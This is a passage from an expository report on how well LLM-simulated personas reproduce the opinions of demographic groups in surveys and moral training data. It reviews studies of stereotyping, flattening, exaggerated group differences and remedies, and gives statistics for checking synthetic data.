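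Kang made a more exact comparison, testing whether a model follows a pattern found in human surveys. When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who answer them differently stays nearly the same whichever question comes first. In the Gallup poll, that share was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, and the pattern holds approximately across 72 data sets. With a persona in the prompt, a small Qwen model gave nearly fixed answers to 7 of 8 pairs of questions, and swapping the answer labels changed some of the results. The experiment therefore couldn't establish whether the model follows the human pattern.

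Developers who want to predict survey results need simulated people who react to question order as real people do. But when the goal is training data that records a person's moral view, any effect of question order is an error, even if a real person would have shown the same effect.

### Stable answers can still be wrong

Simulated people need to give answers that are both reliable and valid. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result is true of the people in question. A simulated farmer who always gives the stereotypical answer is reliable, and could pass every test of wording without accurately representing real farmers.

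Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr measured the two properties separately, according to the research blog post *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the same 123-variable survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples for comparison.

| Source of the answers | Average consistency between waves |
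|---|---|
| Model writes all respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Model builds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Model writes varied personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method reproduced its own results almost as well as the human samples did. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. A developer who chose a method by stability alone would have been choosing among samples that mostly did not resemble people.

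The survey was about food, so the numbers may differ for moral questions. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, but relationships between variables were much less so. This could be a serious weakness in moral data, because a person's moral outlook depends partly on which views they hold together.

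## Measuring which groups are simulated worst

Simulated answers can match a population well on average and still be badly wrong about some of the people in it, so a developer has to measure steerability separately for each group.

### An error for each group

For a group *g* and a set of questions *Q*, the steering error is the average distance between the personas' answers and the real members' answers:

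*E*<sub>*g*</sub> = (1/|*Q*|) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *d*(*P*<sub>M</sub>(*q*, *g*), *P*<sub>H</sub>(*q*, *g*)).

*P*<sub>M</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are again the model's and the people's distributions of answers, and *d* runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for the greatest possible difference. On a yes-or-no question, *d* is the difference between the share of people and the share of personas who say yes. If 70% of a group say yes but 55% of its personas do, *d* is 0.15.

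An average over all personas hides the errors of small groups, because each group counts in proportion to its number of personas. The earlier example of 300 personas in census proportions can illustrate this, with invented errors before and after a developer changes the prompt.

| Group | Personas | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B | 27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
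| Average over personas | 300 | 0.1075 | 0.1025 |

The average improves even though group C's error doubles, so a developer should report the worst group's error as well as the average.

Small groups are also harder to measure. If 30 members of a group answered a survey and half said yes, the true share could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%, so part of the measured error may come from the survey rather than the model.

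### Groups that steering fails to reach

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of measurement standard. It compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to Pew surveys. To score a question with *N* ordered options, it divides the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers by *N* − 1 and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

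To test steering, they chose 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They told the model which group to represent in three ways: as its answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend. For each question they kept whichever version worked best, which favored the models. Most models moved closer to the groups' opinions. But the scores of all groups usually rose by a similar factor, so the groups a model had matched worst generally remained the worst matched, and no disparity disappeared.

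Without steering, every model matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. The models are now old, but later studies still find large gaps between groups.

### People whose views are unusual for their group

A model can also be bad at simulating people who disagree with most of their own group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona "incongruous" if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In one Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

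Each persona in the experiment combined a demographic label with a view on one issue. Seven models wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stated view or its opposite. GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

| Label | View typical of the group | View unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
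| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Each figure is the share of statements that supported the persona's stated view. The average difference is 9.7 percentage points, which is striking because the prompt included the persona's exact view. For politically unusual personas, about a quarter of the statements still opposed that view.

Survey-style tests would not have revealed which views were hard for models to express. Liu and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice version, and the side a model chose was the side it was easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time, little better than chance.

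This failure matters most for people who hold a minority moral view within a minority group. Suppose a religious community makes up 1% of a population, and one in five of its members rejects its usual view that divorce is wrong. These dissenters are 0.2% of the population, so a random draw of 300 personas has a 55% chance of including none of them.

If the personas do include a dissenter, the religious label shifts that persona's answer back towards the community's usual view. A model that removes every dissenter has an error of 0.20 for the community on this question, but this adds only 0.002 to the average error over the whole population.

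Other personas can't easily replace dissenters within a religious community. An atheist may also defend divorce, but probably won't argue from the community's scriptures. Without the dissenters, the data could still include defenses of divorce but lose a moral reason that only they would give.

Testing one trait at a time can miss some of the people who are simulated worst. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found errors that varied across combinations of traits and that single-trait tests would not show. A developer should test at least pairs of traits and include some personas who disagree with their group.

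### Ninety-eight subgroups in Singapore

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of such combinations outside the West, *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*. They used answers from 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions in the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents into 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs. They counted a subgroup's answer to a question only if at least 30 members had responded.

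To find the questions on which subgroups differ, the team took each subgroup's most common answer and calculated a Modal Diversity Score:

score = −Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*m*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*m*) / log<sub>2</sub> min(*S*, *C*).

Here *p*(*m*) is the share of subgroups whose most common answer is *m*, *S* is the number of subgroups and *C* is the number of options. The score is 0 if all subgroups have the same most common answer, and 1 if their most common answers are spread as evenly as possible across the options.

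One question asked how worried people were about a war involving Singapore, with four options. When people were divided into 12 groups by sex and age, the most common answer was "very much" in the four groups of women aged 35 and over, and "not much" in the other eight. The shares are 1/3 and 2/3, so the score for this division is 0.918 / log<sub>2</sub> 4 ≈ 0.46. The question's average score over all the ways of dividing the population was 0.714, among the highest.

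Religious questions divided the subgroups most, with an average score of 0.318. Ethical questions scored only 0.109, but Singaporeans could still disagree about ethics within each subgroup. If 55% of every subgroup gave the same answer and 45% gave another, the score would be 0.

The models were then given a persona, such as a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist, and had to predict that subgroup's most common answer. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on 48 of the subgroups, and seven small open models averaged 45.0%. Models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and worse for Malays, Indians and older people. The number of respondents alone doesn't explain this pattern, because the open models were right 44.8% of the time for Chinese Singaporeans over 65, who had 307 respondents, but 48.9% for those aged 16 to 24, who had only 113.

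Tan and colleagues next trained the open models on the correct answers for the other 50 subgroups. The training set covered single traits and combinations that involved sex, while the test set combined age, ethnicity and religion. Accuracy on the unseen subgroups rose by 17.4 percentage points on average, to 62.4%. The best model, Sailor2, went from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini gained only 2.9 points.

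The team concludes that models learned to combine traits into new personas. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the training and test sets contained the same questions. On 49 of the 214 questions, all subgroups shared the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve a lot just by learning how Singaporeans usually answer. Comparing the trained models with a rule that always gives the country's most common answer to each question would distinguish between these explanations.

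The team reports that after training, relative gaps between groups narrowed in accuracy but widened in the size of errors. The size of an error is the distance between the predicted and the true answer, divided by the length of the scale. The table shows results for each combination of age and ethnicity, averaged over the open models.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 48.9% (Chinese, 16–24) | 67.7% (Chinese, 25–34) |
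| Lowest accuracy | 38.1% (Malay, 35–44) | 55.2% (Malay, 55–64) |
| Accuracy gap | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Accuracy gap as a share of the highest | 22% | 18% |
| Smallest average error | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| Largest average error | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Error gap | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Error gap as a share of the largest | 26% | 33% |

Every subgroup improved with training. The relative gap in errors grew, partly because errors shrank overall, while the absolute gap narrowed slightly. But the absolute gap in accuracy widened, and Malays aged 55 to 64, who started second from the bottom, improved least. Because inequality can appear to rise or fall depending on the measure, a developer should compare the groups' actual errors before and after training.

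The gains hardly carried over to free text. When the models explained their views in conversation, another model judged how well the text matched the subgroup's values compared with GPT-4.1's answers. Training raised the open models' win rate by 2.2 points on average, and several of the changes were not statistically significant. Training on survey numbers may therefore do little for a developer who needs written moral arguments.

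The target also leaves out people who disagree with the majority of their subgroup. A model with perfect accuracy on this task would always give each subgroup's majority answer, even where the majority was 51%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this could silence minority views, and propose training on the full distribution of answers instead. A developer who wants to preserve rare moral views needs to make that change.

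### Less accurate than the survey average

A simple test of a persona is whether it predicts a group's answers more accurately than the survey's average answer does. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on subjects including health, crime and values. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

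Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They made groups too similar on some topics and too different on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased real differences in people's access to services and other lived experiences, which a person might draw on to explain a moral view.

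The survey average is hard to beat because most groups lie fairly close to it, but it is useless for generating diverse data. Work by da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), *Population Fidelity*, shows how to measure what it lacks. Ratto is also one of its authors, so the two studies are not fully independent. Their framework has three parts:

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average error over groups.
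- **Adaptability** compares the typical distance between two groups in the model with that in the survey. It is 1 if they are equal, and falls if the model's groups are either too close together or too far apart.
- **Structure** is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as 0. It is high if the groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model.

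The overall score is the cube root of the product of its three parts, so a model that scores 0 on any part scores 0 overall. A hypothetical yes-or-no question shows why accuracy alone isn't enough.

| Source | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 30% | 70% | | |
| Model | 20% | 70% | 30% | 0.73 | 1 |
| Survey average for everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 |

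The model has the right amount of disagreement but swaps the views of groups B and C. Its structure score is 0. The survey average is more accurate than the model, although it contains no disagreement between groups.

The researchers applied these measures to World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust, with up to 687 demographic combinations from five countries. They tested several open models, some with extra training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method of getting answers, median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06. The survey average was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations.

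Nine of the 52 combinations without extra training produced larger differences between groups than the survey found, but only one of the nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. A developer who makes simulated groups disagree more may therefore just be assigning views to the wrong people.

### Studies disagree about who is simulated worst

The groups with the largest errors vary by study. Lutz and colleagues found lower survey errors for Black personas than for White ones. For their best model, the average distance from real answers was 0.12 for both Black women and Black men, 0.15 for White women and 0.16 for White men. But Smith reported that Pew's twins made particularly large errors for Black adults.

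The experiments differed in too many ways to identify the reason. Lutz and colleagues described personas only by race and gender and read the answers from the model's probabilities, while Pew's twins also had each person's earlier answers. Low survey error also didn't guarantee a good portrayal in free text. In Lutz and colleagues' experiment, Hispanic personas had lower survey errors than White ones, but their self-descriptions were more stereotyped. Self-descriptions were also more stereotyped for nonbinary and Middle Eastern personas, whom the survey part left out.

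The wider literature is just as divided. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that only 29% reached positive conclusions. According to da Silva and colleagues, earlier research on "machine bias" found that the groups models favour vary by model and topic. Ratto found that models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

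A developer therefore can't tell from published results which groups a particular model will get wrong. The results do suggest checking minorities, people with little education or money, and older people first. The developer still has to measure each group's error with the model, questions and format that will produce the training data.

### Other countries and languages

Training on a country's answers can improve the national average without improving results for the groups within it. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models towards Germany and Mexico, using survey questions, paraphrases and answers based on each country's overall results. The Mexican training moved the models' average answers for Mexico closer to the survey's by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall score for groups within Mexico fell by 0.010, and median adaptability there fell from 0.616 to 0.421. The German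 training also lowered the overall score for groups within Germany by 0.021. Country-level gains, such as the movement towards national profiles that Agarwal and colleagues achieved with PLURAL, therefore don't show that a model simulates the groups within a country better.

There is much less evidence on local languages. Da Silva and colleagues used English prompts and training data even for Germans and Mexicans, and Lutz and colleagues also worked only in English. It is unclear whether a model would represent older Malays better if it answered in Malay. A developer could test this by having speakers of both languages check the translations, then running the same personas in each language and calculating each group's error.

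### What might cause the gaps

One plausible cause is that models have seen little text by members of some groups. The Singapore results allow a rough test, because three of the open models specialise in Southeast Asia. Before fine-tuning, SEA-LION was the most accurate of the seven at 53.0%, but the other two specialised models scored 44.0% and 35.6%, below the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B at 51.4%. These models differ in many ways besides their training text, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. A proper test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without extra text from a group. Using a larger model may not help, since Wang and colleagues found that errors in group attitudes, which were most pronounced for religion and ethnic origin, persisted in larger models.

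Another possibility is that models learn about some groups mainly from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' answers with group members' answers and with outsiders' imitations of the group. On one set of questions, answers for a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, as were answers for a nonbinary person in 16. For a White person the count was 23 of 24, but on a larger set of questions it was 15 of 48. The experiment tested the resemblance directly, but the explanation that outsiders wrote much of the relevant training text is still a hypothesis.

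More direct tests suggest that post-training changes which groups a model matches best. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. The later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. AI21's feedback-trained model differed from its base model in the same direction, but by about half as much. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, and these scores describe answers given without personas.

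The Tulu models that Liu, Diab and Fried tested allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. After SFT, the small model followed typical political personas 26 percentage points more often than unusual ones. With DPO the gap was 24 points. For the large model, the gap was 11 points after SFT and 9 with DPO. Preference training therefore didn't create or widen this gap, but the results don't show whether SFT did, because they don't include the base model.

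A model that answers almost at random will best match groups whose answers are evenly divided, so some apparent gaps in accuracy between groups may have nothing to do with what the model has learned about them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they could predict which groups a model would match best from how evenly each group's answers were spread, whatever the model's training. To rule this out, a developer can calculate the error from giving every option equal probability and check that the personas' error is lower for each group.

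## Detecting stereotypes and lost variety within groups

The simulated members of a group may vary too little among themselves (flattening), or simulated groups may differ too much from one another (exaggeration). The size of a group's error doesn't show which kind of error it is, and both kinds can happen even when the average for the whole population is exactly right.

### How a correct average hides both errors

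Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question. Among real people, 55% of group A and 45% of group B say yes. Among the personas, the figures are 95% and 5%.

| | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in group A | 55% | 95% |
| Yes in group B | 45% | 5% |
| Yes overall | 50% | 50% |
| Variance between groups | 0.0025 | 0.2025 |
| Variance within groups | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 1% | 81% |
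| Chance that two members of one group disagree | 49.5% | 9.5% |

The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes, so the total variance is 0.25 in both columns. The variance between groups is the average squared distance of the groups' shares from the overall share. For real people this is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total, and for the personas it is 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81%. Statisticians call this proportion η² (eta squared).

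If a developer generates 100 examples from each group, the data will correctly contain 100 examples of each answer. But only 5 simulated people in group A will answer no, instead of 45. A model trained with the personas in the prompts will learn that group membership almost determines the answer. If the developer removes the personas, the answers will still be balanced, but the data will lack most of the arguments that group A's dissenters would have made.

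On a yes-or-no question with the correct overall share of yes answers, the total variance is fixed, so exaggerating the difference between groups always reduces the variation within them. On a longer scale, one can happen without the other. Suppose two equal-sized groups average 55 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation within each is 25. Group membership explains 25 / (25 + 625) ≈ 4% of the variance (η²). If the personas have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 5, membership explains 25 / (25 + 25) = 50%. η² rises more than tenfold even though the gap between the groups is still correct. A developer therefore needs to measure the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

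Survey companies have run into this problem. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, describe an earlier test in which a simulated sample came within four percentage points of real results on familiar political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest ones. Some of the 30-point error may be noise in the human sample, since the smallest subgroups contain few real people. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulated samples look inaccurate.

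### Less varied than members, and sometimes closer to outsiders

The experiment by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson is the most direct test of flattening in free text. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered as members of the same groups. They collected 100 answers per group from each source.

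The nine questions ranged from what it is like to be a woman in America to opinions on immigration and on chatbots in therapy. The team measured variety within a group in four ways:

- the proportion of distinct words and word pairs;
- the average distance in meaning between two answers;
- the total spread of the answers' meanings;
- the number of different positions, after sorting the answers into categories.

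The models' answers were less varied than those of real members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training, which they say rewards likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because if 55% of a group's members say yes in the training text, a model minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 55%, not 100%. Post-training seems a more likely cause, since it moved models further from real distributions of opinion in comparisons by Sorensen and colleagues.

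The question affected which groups the models portrayed more the way outsiders would. On the two questions where identity was relevant but didn't determine the answer, one of which was about immigration, the team made 48 comparisons per group. Nonbinary personas were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 32 of them, personas with impaired vision and members of Generation Z in 27 each, and women in 26. The researchers found no such resemblance in annotation tasks, such as judging whether a phrase was offensive, because adding an identity hardly changed the answers.

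For example, when GPT-4 discussed immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which a sighted person imagining blindness might well bring up. Many people with impaired vision may share the opinion GPT-4 then expressed, but few would give their eyesight as a reason for it.

### Two tests for caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to detect answers that focus on the persona's identity at the expense of the topic. They define a caricature as an answer that individuates, meaning that readers can tell whom it depicts, and also exaggerates the features that set that person apart. Individuation alone is acceptable because groups do differ in their opinions.

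The method has two stages and compares three kinds of text: the persona's answers about a topic, answers about the same topic from an unspecified "person", and text from the persona with no topic given.

1. **Individuation.** A classifier tries to tell the persona's answers from those of the unspecified person. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If the classifier can't do better than that, the answers are not a caricature and the test stops.
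2. **Exaggeration.** The researchers find the words that best distinguish the persona's topic-free text from the unspecified person's answers about the topic. They use these to build an axis of meaning that runs from the topic to the persona, then measure how closely each text aligns with the persona's end.

The exaggeration score is

(*s* − *s*<sub>topic</sub>) / (*s*<sub>persona</sub> − *s*<sub>topic</sub>),

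where *s* is the alignment of the answers being tested, *s*<sub>topic</sub> that of the unspecified person's answers and *s*<sub>persona</sub> that of the persona's topic-free text. If the three values were 0.30, −0.10 and 0.50, the score would be 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. The answers would then be two thirds of the way from an ordinary response to a general statement about the persona's identity.

When GPT-4 discussed computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, it wrote about identity and activism, but when it simulated an unspecified person, it wrote about computers. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it simulated political groups and marginalised racial or ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. A general topic may leave the model with little to write about except the persona. If so, a specific dilemma about an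 ageing mother should produce fewer caricatures than a request for thoughts on family.

The test doesn't use any human answers, so it is easy to run on a whole data set, but it can't show whether real members would also have brought up their identity. A nurse who mentions hospitals when discussing her mother's care could get a high score even though the mention is reasonable. Developers should therefore read high-scoring answers rather than delete them automatically.

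### When group membership explains too much

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated and real answers on a larger scale, using ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama 3) received the demographic labels of about 100 real respondents per question. In one version of the prompt, the model gave a single answer, and in the other it gave a probability for every option.

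When the models gave probabilities, their overall distributions were close to the human ones. On the American questions, the distance between them was only 0.011 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). But the models linked answers to group membership much too tightly. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to about 67% of the simulated variation. Across seven political categories, the share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24%.

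The simulated groups had too little variety within them, and their averages were also too far apart. With single answers from Sonnet, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Simulated education groups differed by 74 points on whether government should provide for everyone, while the real groups differed by less than 5. Sonnet placed the wrong group highest in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

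Typical differences were much smaller than these examples. On the American questions, the median excess in η² was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and small samples may have produced part of it. If 100 people fall into seven categories, a trait that has nothing to do with their answers will still explain about

(7 − 1) / (100 − 1) ≈ 6%

of the variance by chance. Chen and colleagues calculated the human η² from the full surveys, where thousands of respondents make this effect negligible. The gap between the highest and lowest groups has the same weakness, because the most extreme of several small groups is extreme partly by luck. Chance cannot explain 67% for banks or 74 points for education, but comparisons across 63 countries need particular care. Recalculating the human figures on samples as small as the simulated ones would settle how much of the rest is real.

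Larger models did no better. When giving probabilities for the American questions, Sonnet had a median excess of 10.4 points and the smaller Haiku had 5.9. When giving single answers to the international questions, the larger Llama model had a median excess of 13.6 points and the smaller one had 3.0. A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that answered at random would show no link between groups and answers, and the smaller Llama did predict people's answers less accurately. The comparison is a reason for developers not to rely on size, but all four models are older than the current leading ones, so it doesn't show how today's models behave.

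Chen and colleagues also predicted individual answers with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model beat the table on the American questions, and every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones. A lookup table would still make poor training data, as would the survey average, because personas with the same demographic labels would all give the same answer.

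### Twins of real survey respondents

A Pew Research Center experiment in September 2026 shows that basing personas on real individuals doesn't prevent stereotyping or the loss of variety within groups. Smith reports that the center's simulated twins of its own survey panellists exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

Near-unanimity is especially damaging in training data. If 12% of a population holds a view but only 1% of its twins express it, 1,000 twins will produce 10 examples of that view instead of 120, and preference training may erase even the influence of those 10.

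The Pew Research Center's results fit a wider pattern. In a May 2026 summary of the research, Pew says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much the public disagrees. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues warned in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) about using ChatGPT's personas to estimate public opinion. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that simulated answers misrepresent variation in the population and its subgroups.

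Other simulations have made groups too similar. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a simulated panel called THESEUS pulled every party towards an even split. Its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 points overall. The overall error can be smaller than all three because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

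### Why some gaps grow and others shrink

The direction of the error probably depends on several things, including how a model turns probabilities into answers. For example, a model could have probabilities that match each group's real opinions perfectly but always give the most likely answer.

| Real share saying yes (A, B) | Real gap | Simulated share (A, B) | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 10 points | 100%, 0% | 100 points |
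| 80%, 60% | 20 points | 100%, 100% | 0 points |

A model that always gives each group's majority answer exaggerates the gap between groups when their majority answers differ and erases it when they match. Either way, all variety within the groups is lost. Post-trained models often come close to this, since they tend to repeat one option even when told to choose evenly. That repetition can't be the only cause of the exaggeration, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when the models gave probabilities for every option.

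Another likely influence is how often people write about the group and the subject together. People write more about what liberals and conservatives think of gender roles than about which income groups can't get a doctor's appointment. This fits Ratto's results, in which the models erased differences in access to services but exaggerated other differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

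The size of the real gap also affects whether a simulation exaggerates or understates it. If 90% of one party and 10% of another approve of a president, a simulation has little room to widen the gap, so most errors will narrow it. The parties barely differ in their confidence in banks, so there is plenty of room to exaggerate that gap. A model that assigned a moderate political gap to every question would understate the first difference and exaggerate the second. A model with little information about a question may instead spread its answers evenly in every group, which would explain a pull towards 50%.

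None of the studies varied these influences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A developer can't apply one correction to a whole data set, because halving every gap between simulated groups would help with questions like the one about banks but increase the error wherever the model had already made the gap too small.

### Remedies and how much they help

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced identity labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man. They reasoned that authors' names often appear beside their own writing, while labels such as "a Black person" often appear in text by other people. In all four models, using names often brought answers for Black men and women closer to those of real Black men and women, though a gap remained. Lutz and colleagues also found that names made self-descriptions less stereotyped, but they helped little on survey questions.

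Names can't indicate some identities, such as being nonbinary or having impaired vision. These groups were among those that models most often portrayed the way outsiders would. For these personas, a developer needs another source of detail, such as an interview.

In the same study, raising the sampling temperature made answers more varied, but not as varied as human answers. Yao found that it did little to widen the range of opinions. Two answers can differ in wording but express the same position, so a developer who raises the temperature should count positions as well as measure distances between texts.

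Two models in the study by Chen and colleagues always returned valid probabilities. For these models, asking for probabilities instead of a single answer had a large effect on the overall distribution of answers but a much less reliable effect on group differences.

| Model and survey | Distance from overall distribution: single answer → probabilities | Median excess in η²: single answer → probabilities |
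|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, United States | 0.082 → 0.017 | 8.1 → 10.4 points |
| Sonnet, 63 countries | 0.274 → 0.037 | 10.7 → 10.3 points |
| Llama 70B, United States | 0.072 → 0.016 | 5.1 → 3.1 points |
| Llama 70B, 63 countries | 0.293 → 0.046 | 13.6 → 5.4 points |

Sonnet's overall match to Americans improved almost fivefold, but its excess in η² got slightly worse, so a developer who checked only the overall distribution would think the problem was solved.

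Richer personas have the best measured effect in reducing exaggeration. In Park and colleagues' revised results, personas built from interviews and survey answers showed about 61% less excess correlation between attitudes and political ideology than label-based personas did. The result for Pew's twins suggests that not every kind of profile will have this effect.

Adding more personas doesn't help if they all have the same bias. When Verasight raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

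If a developer already has survey answers to the question, the surest remedy is to assign the verdicts instead of letting the model choose them. In the opening example, the developer could instruct 55 of group A's 100 personas to argue for yes and 45 to argue for no. PLURAL similarly uses each real respondent's survey answers to determine which reply is preferred. Assigning verdicts fixes both their gap and their spread, but the model can still write stereotyped arguments, so the reasons need a different test.

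### Statistics to calculate before accepting the data

All but the last of the following statistics require answers from real members of each group. The right-hand column applies them to the opening example, where members of the two real groups say yes 55% and 45% of the time, while their simulated personas say yes 95% and 5% of the time.

| Statistic | Calculation | Warning sign | Opening example |
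|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | Variance among a group's personas divided by variance among its real members | Well below 1 means flattening | 0.0475 / 0.2475 ≈ 0.19 |
| Gap ratio | Simulated difference between two groups divided by the real difference | Above 1 means exaggeration, 0 to 1 compression, and below 0 a reversed difference | 90 / 10 = 9 |
| Excess in η² | Share of variance explained by group among personas, minus the share among people | Far from 0 in either direction | 81% − 1% = 80 points |
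| Near-unanimity | Share of groups in which at least 95% give the same answer | Much higher for personas than for people | 100% for personas, 0% for people |
| Consistency across questions | Share of variance explained by the first principal component | Much higher for personas than for people | Needs several questions |
| Variety of free text | Average distance in meaning between answers from one group | Much lower for personas than for people | Needs written answers |
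| Missing answers | Share of refusals and unusable answers in each group | High overall, or uneven between groups | None |

The first principal component is the single dimension that captures the most variation across a set of questions. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) use it to compare 28 models' answers to 52 questions about attitudes with Americans' answers. If one left-right dimension explained 20% of the variation among people but 60% among personas, the personas would be too ideologically consistent, even if their answers to each question had the right distribution. People often combine views that don't seem to belong together, such as opposing both abortion and the death penalty, and these combinations are part of the moral diversity that the data is supposed to preserve.

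Discarding refusals and unusable answers can change who is represented in the data. The smaller Llama model gave unusable output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on the international questions. If a model refuses more often when answering as a religious conservative than as a secular liberal, dropping the refusals will unintentionally tilt the data towards the liberal.

The human and simulated samples should be the same size for each statistic, so that chance affects both equally. Where the real gap is close to zero, a trivial difference can make the gap ratio enormous, so the difference in percentage points is more useful. A developer can judge how large a discrepancy is acceptable by splitting the human sample at random and calculating the same statistics for each half. The difference between the halves is the amount of disagreement to expect from chance alone. The developer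 should set the limits before generating the full data set and apply them to each group and question separately, because averaging a gap ratio of 0 with one of 2 gives a perfect score of 1.

*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) recommends three preliminary tests before paying for large-scale validation with people. One is to check whether simulated groups differ in the ways researchers would expect from existing knowledge of the subject. This can expose a model that has the differences backwards, but a model that caricatures groups passes easily, because stereotypes are the differences people expect. Passing should therefore never replace the comparison with real answers. If a question fails that comparison, the developer can assign its verdicts from survey data or leave the question out.

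## Checking whether personas give a group's reasons or only its conclusions

Suppose a friend is hiding upstairs because he owes a neighbour a small sum and feels embarrassed. The neighbour knocks and asks whether he is in. Two major traditions in Western ethics forbid you to lie and say no. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), judges actions by their effect on people's happiness. He admits that a lie can help someone get past a momentary embarrassment, but argues that lying weakens people's trust in each other's word, on which much of their well-being depends. Immanuel Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797), treats truthfulness as an unconditional duty to everyone.

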